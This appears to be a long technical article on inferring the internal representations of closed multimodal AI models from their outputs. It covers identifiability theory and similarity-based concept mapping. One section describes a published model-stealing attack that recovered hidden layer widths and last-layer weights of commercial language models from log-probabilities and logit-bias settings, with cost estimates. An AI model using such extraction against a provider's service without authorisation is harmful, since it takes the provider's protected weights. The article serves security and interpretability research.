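# Inferring the Internal Representations of Closed Multimodal Models from Their Outputs

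## What does a closed multimodal model hide, and what can an outsider observe?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. An image generator turns a written description into a picture. Both are multimodal models, meaning they handle more than one kind of data. Between input and output, such a model computes long arrays of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes a picture or concept is the model's representation of it.

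A closed model is one that outsiders can only query. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their best systems as a service but keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model computes) and the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) on their own servers. Researchers who want to know what these models have learned about the visual world therefore choose inputs carefully and infer what is going on inside from the outputs.

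### From a picture to an answer

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a chessboard, 1,024 pixels on each side, and asks where the white knight stands. The service shrinks the photo if it exceeds a size limit, then cuts it into square patches. OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models, so this photo becomes a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 patches. *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to sending images to its Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes a 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 patches.

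A colour patch of the larger size is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values. In the standard design, a neural network called the image encoder turns each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes all the vectors through many layers. At each layer, the vector for one patch takes in information from the others, so a vector that at first encoded only pale wood can end up encoding part of a knight on a light square. A small connecting network then converts the results into vectors that the language model can accept alongside those for the words of the question. These vectors are internal embeddings, an embedding being a vector that represents an input or a concept. The language model runs them all through its own layers and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The service picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the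 process until the answer is complete.

So the model has separate representations of the knight in the encoder, in the vectors passed to the language model, and in every later layer. These can contain different information. The encoder might represent the knight's exact square while the language model's layers lose it. Or the information might survive to the last layer, but the readout, the process that turns internal information into an answer, might still not produce the right word.

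Companies publish little about how they build their flagship models, which may not follow the textbook layout. Some designs, for example, have no separate image encoder. OpenAI gives a patch size in its billing rules, but the network itself may use a different grid.

### From a prompt to a picture

An image generator begins with a text encoder, which turns a prompt such as "a white knight on a chessboard" into vectors. In a diffusion model, a common type of generator, the next step starts from a small array of random noise. A network removes a little of the noise, steered by the prompt's vectors, and does so again over many steps. What remains is a latent code, a compressed internal description of a picture. A decoder expands the code into pixels. In symbols, with c for the prompt's vectors and z for the code:

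z(t − 1) = f(z(t), t, c), repeated until t = 0, and then picture = D(z(0)).

The original version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, worked on a code of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers and decoded it into a picture of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many. Other generators predict a picture as a sequence of image tokens, much as a language model predicts text, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. In either design, the representations are in the prompt's vectors, the activations of the network that builds the code, and the code itself, but an outsider receives only the decoder's output.

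### What researchers do when they can look inside

White-box methods read a model's internals. The best known is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers might run several thousand chessboard photos through a model, save the activation vector h from one layer for each photo, and fit a classifier, often the linear softmax(Wh + b), to predict the knight's square from h. If the classifier succeeds on photos it was not fitted to, that layer contains information about the square, though the model may not use it. Another technique measures the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of pictures. The pattern of these distances, called the representational geometry, lets researchers compare two models even when their individual neurons don't correspond. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers overwrite the activations from one photo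 with those from another and check whether the answer changes to the other photo's square. A probe can find the square even in a model that always answers wrongly, which no method that uses only answers can do.

### What a closed service returns

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a generative model as a probability distribution p̂ from which a user draws an output Y for a chosen input x. A user with black-box access gets only Y, while gray-box access provides a little more information, such as the probability p̂(Y | x) that the model assigned to the output.

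If a service reports probabilities, one query may show that the model gave 0.5 to one square and 0.4 to its neighbour. If it doesn't, the researcher has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. A frequency estimated from n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so estimating a probability near one half to within three percentage points takes about a thousand queries. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear. Asking the model to state its confidence in words doesn't help much either. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a probability written in the text may not match the one in the model's output distribution.

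Gray-box access has narrowed. In July 2025, Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Google's Gemini models would return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) for the chosen token and its main alternatives. Newer versions dropped them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.x models omit them by design. The reply does not cover Gemini 4. Google released Argon, then the most capable Gemini 4 version, on October 13, 2026.

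OpenAI still offers token log-probabilities, but not for the models that researchers would most like to study. *Create a model response*, the reference for OpenAI's programming interface, lists them as an optional output. According to *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when they set reasoning effort to "none", so that the model answers without first working through the problem. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Researchers can therefore still do gray-box work on the first three, although the probabilities describe each model with its reasoning switched off.

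The same restriction applies to temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Google likewise tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove temperature and related controls from their requests. An outsider can still repeat a question many times, but the provider decides how the sampling works.

Providers also restrict access to their models' reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that users never receive Claude's raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, and the full version is returned only in encrypted form. Several Claude models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also offers its models' reasoning tokens in encrypted form.

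Some information comes out as a by-product of using the service. Anthropic charges for the full hidden reasoning, so the bill shows how long the reasoning was even when the text is withheld. Token counts for images follow published formulas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI multiplies the patch count by 1.2, so the chessboard photo counts as 1,229 tokens. Users can also time the responses, although network delays and server load make these measurements less accurate.

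Embeddings would be the most useful output, but OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* marks them as unsupported for that model. Google sells a multimodal embedding model, gemini-embedding-2, which places text, images, video and audio in one shared space. Its vectors are real embeddings from inside that model, but it would be a mistake to assume that Gemini 4 has the same geometry.

### The model and the system around it

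A closed model seldom answers a query alone. Michaelov and colleagues note that the system around it may include hidden instructions from the provider, content filters, web search, stored information about the user, and undisclosed rules for picking tokens. They call the result a credit assignment problem, because an outsider can't tell which component produced a given behaviour. They discuss language models, and images make the problem harder.

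Image generation is the clearest case. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images but outputs only text. When a user asks for a picture, it calls a tool that selects a separate GPT Image model to generate it. If a knight in the picture has five legs, the error may come from Astra's request or from the image generator. Either way, the picture is poor evidence that GPT-6 represents knights as having five legs. Claude cannot generate images, so an experiment that needs both image input and image output has to pair it with another developer's generator.

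Resizing is less visible. Anthropic shrinks a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,456 by 819 for its standard-resolution models and to 2,576 by 1,449 for Claude 4.7 and later models. This can erase small print before the image reaches the model, and an experimenter who overlooks it would mistake a preprocessing failure for a failure of representation. Because the size limits are public, experimenters can avoid the problem by sending images that already fit.

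It is hard for an outsider to be sure that two experiments tested the same model. Michaelov and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. On October 8, 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script that still requests the old model will run without an error and collect data on the new one. OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions that developers can keep using, but GPT-6 Astra has only one, with the same undated name as the model.

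Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models cannot support research into mechanisms that reads internal states, and that they can support interpretation from behaviour "only in principle", if someone first solves the problems of versions, credit and missing information. They allow studies of a closed product as a whole, provided its version stays fixed and nobody claims to know why it behaves as it does. This position seems about right, and it is less restrictive than it may appear. A researcher can soundly conclude that a service, queried in a particular month, groups certain pictures together, but needs a further argument to conclude that its image encoder does so.

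### Reasoning from behaviour

As researchers have lost access to models' internals, they have turned from inspecting models directly to analysing their behaviour, a shift described in *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) traces its behavioural approach to cognitive psychology, which for decades has inferred people's mental representations, such as the structure of their categories, from the choices they make.

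The psychologist combines a guess at the hidden representation with a rule for how that representation leads to choices. Suppose a person keeps picking the crimson card over the orange one as the better match for "strawberry". If people tend to pick the better match, then crimson must lie nearer the centre of that person's idea of a strawberry. With enough choices, the psychologist can search for the representation that makes all of them most probable. But if the rule is wrong, for example because people actually favour the card on the left, the fitted representation will be wrong however many choices go into it.

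Zhu and colleagues put GPT-4 in the role of the human participant and gave it pairs of colours, written as numerical codes. They use "representation" to mean a probability distribution over colours, which they built from GPT-4's answers. This distribution is not a pattern of activations, and whether the two correspond is an open question in every study of this type. They set GPT-4's temperature to 1.0 so that its answers would follow its learned probabilities. GPT-6 Astra no longer offers this control.

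Models are in some ways better subjects than people. They don't tire, a new session carries over nothing from the last one unless the provider has added a memory, and researchers can test a method on an open model and compare the result with its actual activations. But a provider can replace a model with a newer version partway through an experiment, a problem that doesn't arise with human subjects.

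How much researchers can infer from a model's outputs depends on what they want to learn, and the easiest thing to learn is which concepts the model treats as alike. If a VLM consistently rates a knight as more similar to a bishop than to a rook, even when the question is reworded, its behaviour has a structure that researchers can draw as a map. The points on this map are also embeddings, but they are fitted to the model's behaviour. The map can accurately summarise the model's judgments even if the distances inside the model are quite different.

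Establishing what information a model encodes is harder, and success is stronger evidence than failure. If a VLM correctly names the knight's square on hundreds of unfamiliar chessboards, with no tools and no hint in the question, it must have encoded the knight's position. If it fails, the cause is unclear. OpenAI warns that its models struggle with chess positions, but doesn't identify why in that warning. Resizing may have blurred the piece, the encoder may never have registered the square, or the activations may contain the square but the model fails to report it.

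How the model is built is the hardest thing to infer, because very different designs can give the same answers. Zhao and colleagues distinguish multimodal systems that link separate models in a pipeline from those that handle text and images as one sequence in a shared internal space. An outsider sees both kinds take a prompt and return a picture. Telling designs apart requires evidence that only one of them would produce, such as errors that cluster where the borders between image patches would fall.

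## Can outputs determine an internal representation, even in principle?

Two models can give identical answers to every question while the numbers inside them differ. Before judging any experiment on a closed model, it helps to know how much someone could learn from perfect knowledge of its outputs. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if the observable data determine it, either exactly or up to a stated class of transformations. For example, the height differences between the houses on a street determine every house's height up to one unknown constant added to them all.

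### The standard model and its blind spot

Most of the theory concerns the last step of a language model. Let x be the input, which for a VLM means the picture, the question and whatever part of the answer the model has already written. Let y be a possible next token. The network turns x into a vector f(x), the activations of its final layer, and stores another vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token. The probability of y is then proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), or in full:

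p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), summing over all tokens y′.

The dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is the token's logit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers among the models that fit this description. The network that computes f can have any depth and design.

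Now take any invertible matrix A. Replace f(x) by Af(x), and g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The logits become

(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y).

Every logit stays the same, and so does every probability and everything the model is likely to write.

The internal geometry can change a great deal, though. Suppose a model encodes a photo of a knight as f(x₁) = (1, 0) and a photo of a bishop as f(x₂) = (1, 1). The cosine similarity of these vectors, which measures how closely their directions match, is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Let A = diag(1, 10), which multiplies the second coordinate by ten. The vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine similarity falls to 1/√101, or about 0.10. A⁻ᵀ divides the second coordinate of every unembedding by ten. A token with g = (2, 3) had a logit of 2 + 3 = 5 for the bishop photo. Its unembedding is now (2, 0.3),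 and its logit is still 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.

Even the nearest neighbours can change. Suppose a photo of a rook is at (3, 0). Before the change, the knight is at distance 1 from the bishop and 2 from the rook; afterwards, the distances are 10 and 2. An outsider who knew every probability exactly still couldn't tell which piece the model encodes as closer to the knight.

Some properties survive multiplication by A. If a linear probe with weights w separates knights from bishops in the original activations, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same scores in the transformed ones. And if the vector from "white knight" to "black knight" equals the vector from "white bishop" to "black bishop", the two remain equal after the transformation. So the outputs may still determine which concepts a linear probe could find, even though they don't determine distances and angles.

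### What exact probabilities fix

To see that nothing worse than a linear map can go wrong, compare a token y with a reference token y₀. The denominator cancels, leaving

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Each of these log-odds is a linear measurement of f(x), taken along a direction that the outsider doesn't know. Suppose f(x) has M coordinates, and pick M tokens whose directions g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that no direction is a combination of the others. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix L. If a second model, with f′ and L′, gives the same probabilities, then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input, and therefore

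f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x).

The matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ doesn't depend on x, so one linear map converts all of the second model's embeddings into the first model's. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives a proof of this kind for the whole model family. The result requires a "diversity" condition. The tokens must supply M independent directions, and the input embeddings must vary in all M dimensions, which guarantees that the map is invertible. Language models have plenty of tokens for this. GPT-2 has about 50,000, and embeddings in its largest version have only 1,600 coordinates.

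Researchers can easily discard that diversity. If they look only at the probabilities of "yes" and "no", they get one log-odds value per picture, which is a single measurement of a vector with thousands of coordinates.

The result also covers only the final layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. This limit matters a lot for a VLM because f(x) is the state from which the model picks its next word, after many layers have mixed the picture and the question. The image encoder produces its vectors much earlier, so the result doesn't cover them.

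### Nearly equal outputs

The theorem requires exact probabilities, which no outsider has, and its conclusion can fail when two models' probabilities differ even slightly. The usual way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p′(y)), which is zero only when they are equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map brings one model's embeddings close to the other's.

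A two-dimensional example shows how the construction works. In one image classifier, the labels' unembeddings point outwards from the centre of a circle, like the numbers on a clock, and the embeddings of each label's pictures cluster along the same direction as its unembedding. A second model has the labels in a shuffled order, with each cluster moved together with its unembedding. Every picture's embedding still points towards the right label, so the two models differ only in the probabilities they give the other labels. Lengthening all the unembeddings pushes the right label's probability towards 1 in both models, so the KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero. The embeddings don't move, so the two models' embeddings still differ by the shuffle, which isn't a linear map.

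In a simulation, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when one set of embeddings is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, with embeddings of only two dimensions. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between the embeddings was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small. It shows only that equally good models can arrange concepts differently.

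Models whose outputs are close under a stricter distance do have similar embeddings. This log-likelihood variance distance compares log-probabilities, so a token that falls from one in a million to one in a billion counts as a large change even though it barely affects the KL divergence. For each token, Nielsen and colleagues rescale the two models' log-probabilities and measure how much the gap between them varies across inputs. They do the same across tokens for each input, and the distance is the largest result. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even the small CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

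In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) found a simpler alternative, the logit distance, which is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits after centring them on zero. A small logit distance also guarantees that the models' embeddings are nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence can give the same guarantee if no token's probability ever drops below some floor τ, because the squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the floor can't be higher than 1/100,000, so the multiplier is at least 53 million.

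They also tested how this affects concepts. They trained a "teacher" network on synthetic pictures of birds so that a linear probe could identify attributes such as crest colour, and then trained "student" networks to imitate its outputs. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds at least as accurately as the teacher, but linear probes on their activations identified the attributes barely more often than the 3% expected from guessing. Probes did far better on students that matched the teacher's logits, and for one version came within 17 percentage points of their accuracy on the teacher. This result is a concern for anyone who trains an open copy of a closed model on its answers and then studies the copy's activations.

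### Why full logits reveal a model's width

Logits reveal more than answers do because the last layer is linear. If W is the matrix whose rows are the unembeddings, the logits for an input x are Wf(x). Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a width of two, meaning that f(x) has two coordinates. Each list of five logits is then a linear combination of the two columns of W, so every list lies in the same plane in five-dimensional space, however many prompts one tries. The number of linearly independent lists stops growing at two, which reveals the width. The plane also reveals W, but only up to an unknown invertible matrix, the same ambiguity as with A, because any two independent vectors in the plane would serve equally well as columns.

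Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied the idea to commercial systems, with OpenAI's permission. The services didn't return full logits, so the researchers reconstructed them from partial log-probabilities and a setting that let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. They found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of ada and babbage almost perfectly, up to a linear map. They estimated that doing the same for gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000, but didn't try it.

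In a test on GPT-2 Small, an open model with a nominal width of 768, the method gave 757 because the model used only 757 dimensions. Outputs reveal the dimensions that a model uses, which may be fewer than its designers gave it.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive, and access to log-probabilities has narrowed further since. The 2024 results therefore describe old text-only models and probably can't be repeated on the leading VLMs of late 2026.

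The attack stopped at one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go deeper because the earlier layers are non-linear. They did prove that the ambiguity in the last layer is smaller than the standard model implies. In principle, one can recover W up to an orthogonal transformation, which only rotates or reflects and so preserves distances and angles, but they had no efficient algorithm for doing this. Their result is consistent with the example of the knight and the bishop, because that example allows f to be any function, whereas a real transformer (the usual design for language models) can't produce every function.

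### An older argument about minds

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about mental images. Some held that people store something like a picture, while others thought that people store abstract propositions, such as "the knight attacks the king". In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, John Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it.

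Anderson divided the mind's work into encoding a stimulus (E), transforming the internal representation (T) and decoding it into a response (D). Suppose a rival theory uses different representations, and let φ be a map that turns each old representation into a new one without losing any distinctions. Define

E* = φE, T* = φTφ⁻¹, D* = Dφ⁻¹.

Then D*T*E* = Dφ⁻¹φTφ⁻¹φE = DTE, so the rival theory predicts the same response as the original to every stimulus. In the standard model, A corresponds to φ, and A⁻ᵀ is the compensating change in the process.

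Anderson analyzed an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. On the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and changes one number, the letter's orientation, in equally small steps. Both theories predict the same answers and the same increase in response time for letters that need more turning.

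Experiments can still rule out whole classes of theories, because when one theory makes a wrong prediction, all equivalent theories make it too.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, still dismissed the argument, comparing it to a crank's insistence that nobody can tell whether the earth is round or flat. He distinguished weak equivalence, in which two theories predict the same responses, from strong equivalence, in which they also go through the same steps. Response times provide evidence about those steps. If one theory derives the times from an arbitrary equation and another derives them from the number of operations it posits, psychologists will rightly prefer the second. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regarded evidence about relative complexity as the main kind available for computational theories.

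Anderson had anticipated the objection. The imitating theory takes one step for every step of the original, so its timing will match if each step can run fast enough. He also thought that assuming an angle changes slowly was no more arbitrary than assuming a picture turns slowly. That answer works for the letters, but it is harder to defend when one format makes a task easy and another makes it laborious. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, Herbert Simon compared a list of coordinates with a drawing of two crossing lines. Both can contain the same information, but finding where the lines cross requires solving simultaneous equations with the list and only looking with the drawing. Simon called such representations informationally but not computationally equivalent.

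Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, raised another mathematical objection, denying that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The objection applies wherever one representation discards information that another keeps. For example, a model that stores only "a knight near the centre" can't imitate one that stores the exact square.

Anderson conceded that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice. If people processed spatial material much faster than verbal material, a theory with a single format would have to explain why the mind processes verbal material more slowly than it could. He thought such evidence might show that people have two formats, but not what either format is like. He wanted decisive physiological data to settle that, but didn't expect to get it soon.

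The best reply seems to be independent knowledge of the machinery, and AI researchers have much more of it than psychologists did. Carlini and colleagues could draw a firm conclusion because they knew that the last step was linear. Anderson's argument depends on the freedom to adjust the process, and the standard model removes most of that freedom because its readout has to be a dot product, so only linear changes can compensate. If the readout could be any function, one could replace f with any invertible distortion of it. With open models, researchers can also read the activations, which are roughly the physiological evidence that Anderson lacked.

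Response times carry over less well from human studies to models. A standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, so an easy word takes about as long as a hard one. The amount of hidden reasoning, which may appear on a provider's bill, is a closer counterpart to human thinking time. But this is only how much the model wrote before answering, which is indirect evidence about its activations.

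*Representation in large language models* (2025) revives the argument in philosophy. It concludes that the behaviour of a person called Maha, however flexible, can't establish whether she is using an internal map, and that the same is true of language models. The paper uses "representation" in a stricter sense than a pattern of activations that carries information. Reliable answers about the knight's square can show that a VLM encodes the knight's position, but not whether it does so as a grid, a list or a set of heuristics.

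### With only sampled text or images

Both negative results, the ambiguity of A and Anderson's argument, still apply when a service returns only text, because samples can't distinguish two models that have exactly the same probabilities.

The positive theorem holds only under ideal conditions. With unlimited repetitions, a researcher could recover the probabilities by counting answers. An unknown but constant temperature would not matter, because it divides every logit by the same number, and A already covers such a rescaling. But if the service removes unlikely tokens before sampling, no number of repetitions will reveal their log-odds. Precision is a bigger problem, because estimating the probability of a token that appears 1% of the time to within 0.1% of its value takes about 100 million samples from a single prompt. This rules out recovering the width and last layer of a large model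 by counting.

Counting sampled answers measures the probabilities of common outputs well, but Nielsen and colleagues found that these are not enough to guarantee similar representations. The guarantees also depend on rare outputs. The most extreme pair of simulated models had a KL divergence of 0.0001, so an outsider would need about 46,000 answers just to tell them apart with confidence.

Hidden reasoning adds a further complication. If a model writes a reasoning text r before its answer y, the probability of the answer is an average over everything it might have written:

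p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(y | x, r), summing over all r.

Each p(y | x, r) fits the standard model, but their average over r generally doesn't. The theorem therefore applies only to someone who can see r, and several leading services hide it.

Results in learning theory support the same conclusion. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the linear-algebra idea from single tokens to longer continuations, and gives a method for using logit queries to learn a simple model with a short hidden state. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an efficient algorithm with access to logits can closely copy the output distribution of any model with approximately this structure. Without logits, even a model with a hidden state of two numbers can generate a problem called noisy parity, in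 which the last bit of each sequence depends on whether a secret subset of the earlier bits contains an odd number of ones, with occasional random errors. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from examples alone.

That hardness result applies to someone who passively collects text, and a researcher who can choose and repeat prompts has an easier problem. The positive result requires the approximation to improve much faster as the hidden state grows than Golowich and colleagues measured in a real model. As the bird experiment showed, a copy with the right output distribution may still have the wrong representations.

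Almost none of the positive results carry over to image generators, whose output is a picture rather than a choice from a short list of tokens with visible probabilities. In a diffusion model, one can multiply the latent code z by an invertible matrix B, adjust the denoising network to match, and replace the decoder D with one that first applies B⁻¹. The model then produces the same pictures from codes with a different geometry. Some generators choose image tokens one at a time, but the user sees only the decoded pixels.

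The ambiguity does not affect the similarity judgements a model expresses. These judgements are outputs, so they and any embeddings fitted to the judgements stay the same whichever matrix A describes the activations.

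## How do similarity judgments yield a map of a model's concepts?

The psychologist Roger Shepard argued that whatever in the brain stands for a square needn't itself be square, but it should be more like whatever stands for a rectangle than like whatever stands for the taste of a fruit. In 1970 he and Susan Chipman had people judge how alike American states are in shape, once from the names alone and once from outlines. The two sets of judgments had much the same structure. Researchers could therefore study the relations among mental representations without having access to them or knowing what they consist of.

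Researchers can ask a closed model how similar things are, then arrange those things as points so that the ones it treats as similar lie close together. This maps the model's judgments, but the distances inside the model may be different.

### Ratings and multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling turns a table of similarities into coordinates. For example, a VLM might rate the similarity of pairs of chess pieces from 1 to 9, giving the knight and bishop 8, the bishop and rook 6, and the knight and rook 5. Subtracting each rating from 9 gives dissimilarities of 1, 3 and 4, which three points on a line at 0, 1 and 4 reproduce exactly. A queen with dissimilarities of 5 from the knight, 4 from the bishop and 3 from the rook would not fit on this line. A point 3 beyond the rook, for instance, is 7 from the knight. In a plane, with the other pieces at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0), a queen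 at (4, 3) has distances of 5, 4.2 and 3, which is nearly right. A computer does the same for hundreds of items, and the researcher chooses the number of dimensions.

The non-metric version uses only the rank order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether the step from 8 to 9 means as much as the step from 2 to 3. The usual measure of misfit is Kruskal's stress:

stress = √(Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd²), summing over all pairs.

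Here d is a distance on the map, and d̂ is the nearest value that would put the pairs in the right order. Rank order provides a lot of information, because 360 items form 64,620 pairs, while an eight-dimensional map of them has only 2,880 coordinates. Rotating the finished map doesn't change its distances, so its axes have no meaning until someone aligns them with something else.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, made maps of this size. They used photos of 360 rocks, twelve from each of 30 geological types, and had VLMs rate how similar each pair looked. For GPT-4o, the only closed model, they averaged the 20 most likely answers for each pair, weighted by probability, which gave finer ratings than whole numbers. (GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide the log-probabilities needed for this.) The open VLMs, which included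 Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout, gave one whole number per pair. For comparison, Sanders and colleagues made maps from the internal embeddings of CLIP, an open model trained to match images with captions, and ResNet-50, an image classifier.

They then used Procrustes analysis to rotate, shift and stretch each map to fit a human map with eight dimensions. GPT-4o's positions correlated with people's at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for hue on a scale from red to green. The average over all eight dimensions was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for the largest Qwen2.5-VL, 0.65 for CLIP and 0.54 for ResNet-50. When the researchers allowed GPT-4o's map ten dimensions, its correlation with people on hue rose to 0.80. Two extra dimensions of noise would be very unlikely to raise the correlation that much across 360 rocks, so GPT-4o's ratings must have contained information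 about hue that the smaller map left out.

A second test used an older experiment in which people learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. According to a standard theory, the generalized context model, people compare a new rock with the examples they remember from each category. Similarity falls with distance d on the map as exp(−cd), and the chance of choosing a category rises with the rock's total similarity to its members. With three adjustable parameters, the model explained 83.5% of the variation in people's choices with the human map and about 89% with GPT-4o's.

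Sanders and colleagues suggest that VLM judgments are a "denoised" version of human perception. The human map was noisy, because most pairs had only one or two ratings. But GPT-4o's advantage almost vanished when the theory could use five more dimensions and weight each one separately. The human map then explained 92.1% of the variation, and GPT-4o's explained just under 93%. Qwen2.5-VL matched the human axes as well as GPT-4o did, yet its map explained only 75.7% of the variation under the simple theory and 89.4% under the extended one. Its map probably had the right dimensions in the wrong proportions, which the alignment step could correct by stretching each axis but the simple theory could not.

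### The odd one out

Similarity ratings have three drawbacks. Models can use number scales oddly (GPT-4o clustered its ratings near the low end), and the number of pairs grows quickly (1,854 objects form 1.7 million pairs). A model's rating may also depend on which item comes first, but a map has only one distance for each pair. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) allowed for this by having language models rate pairs of 67 words in both orders. This took 4,489 questions, while each person answered 2,211.

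In a triplet judgment, the model sees three items and picks the odd one out, so it needs no scale. Sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), a method that psychologists developed for human judgments, turns these choices into a map. It gives each object a vector x whose entries are all zero or more. It assumes that whoever is choosing compares the three pairs and tends to reject the object left out of the most similar pair. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) gives the probability that object k is the odd one out as

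P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

Suppose the map has two dimensions, one for animals and one for food, with chicken at (1.5, 1), dog at (2, 0) and bread at (0, 1). The dot products are 3 for chicken and dog, 1 for chicken and bread, and 0 for dog and bread. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. The probability that chicken and dog are chosen as the closest pair, leaving bread as the odd one out, is therefore 20.1/23.8, or 0.84. The probability of being the odd one out is 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for chicken.

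Fitting works backwards from the choices. The computer starts with random vectors and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

−Σ log P(observed choice) + λ Σ|x|.

If the model under study picked bread, the triplet adds −log 0.84 = 0.17 to the first sum. If it picked the chicken, the triplet adds 3.2, and the computer will move dog and bread closer together to reduce the total. The second sum, taken over every coordinate of every object, is a sparsity penalty. It pushes a coordinate to zero unless the coordinate improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

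These constraints also fix the directions of the axes, which are arbitrary in multidimensional scaling. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees would preserve every dot product, but it would move bread to (−0.7, 0.7), and SPoSE doesn't allow negative entries. Each dimension therefore measures how much of some property an object has, and researchers can usually name the property by looking at the objects with the highest values.

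### A map of 1,854 objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied SPoSE to two closed models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They gave the models 4.7 million triplets that more than 12,000 people had already judged, drawn from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. Gemini saw three photos side by side. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't take images, so it read each object's name and a short description. These triplets were only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible, but each pair of objects appears in about eight of them on average.

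Du and colleagues fitted a separate map to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions, the number in an existing human map.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
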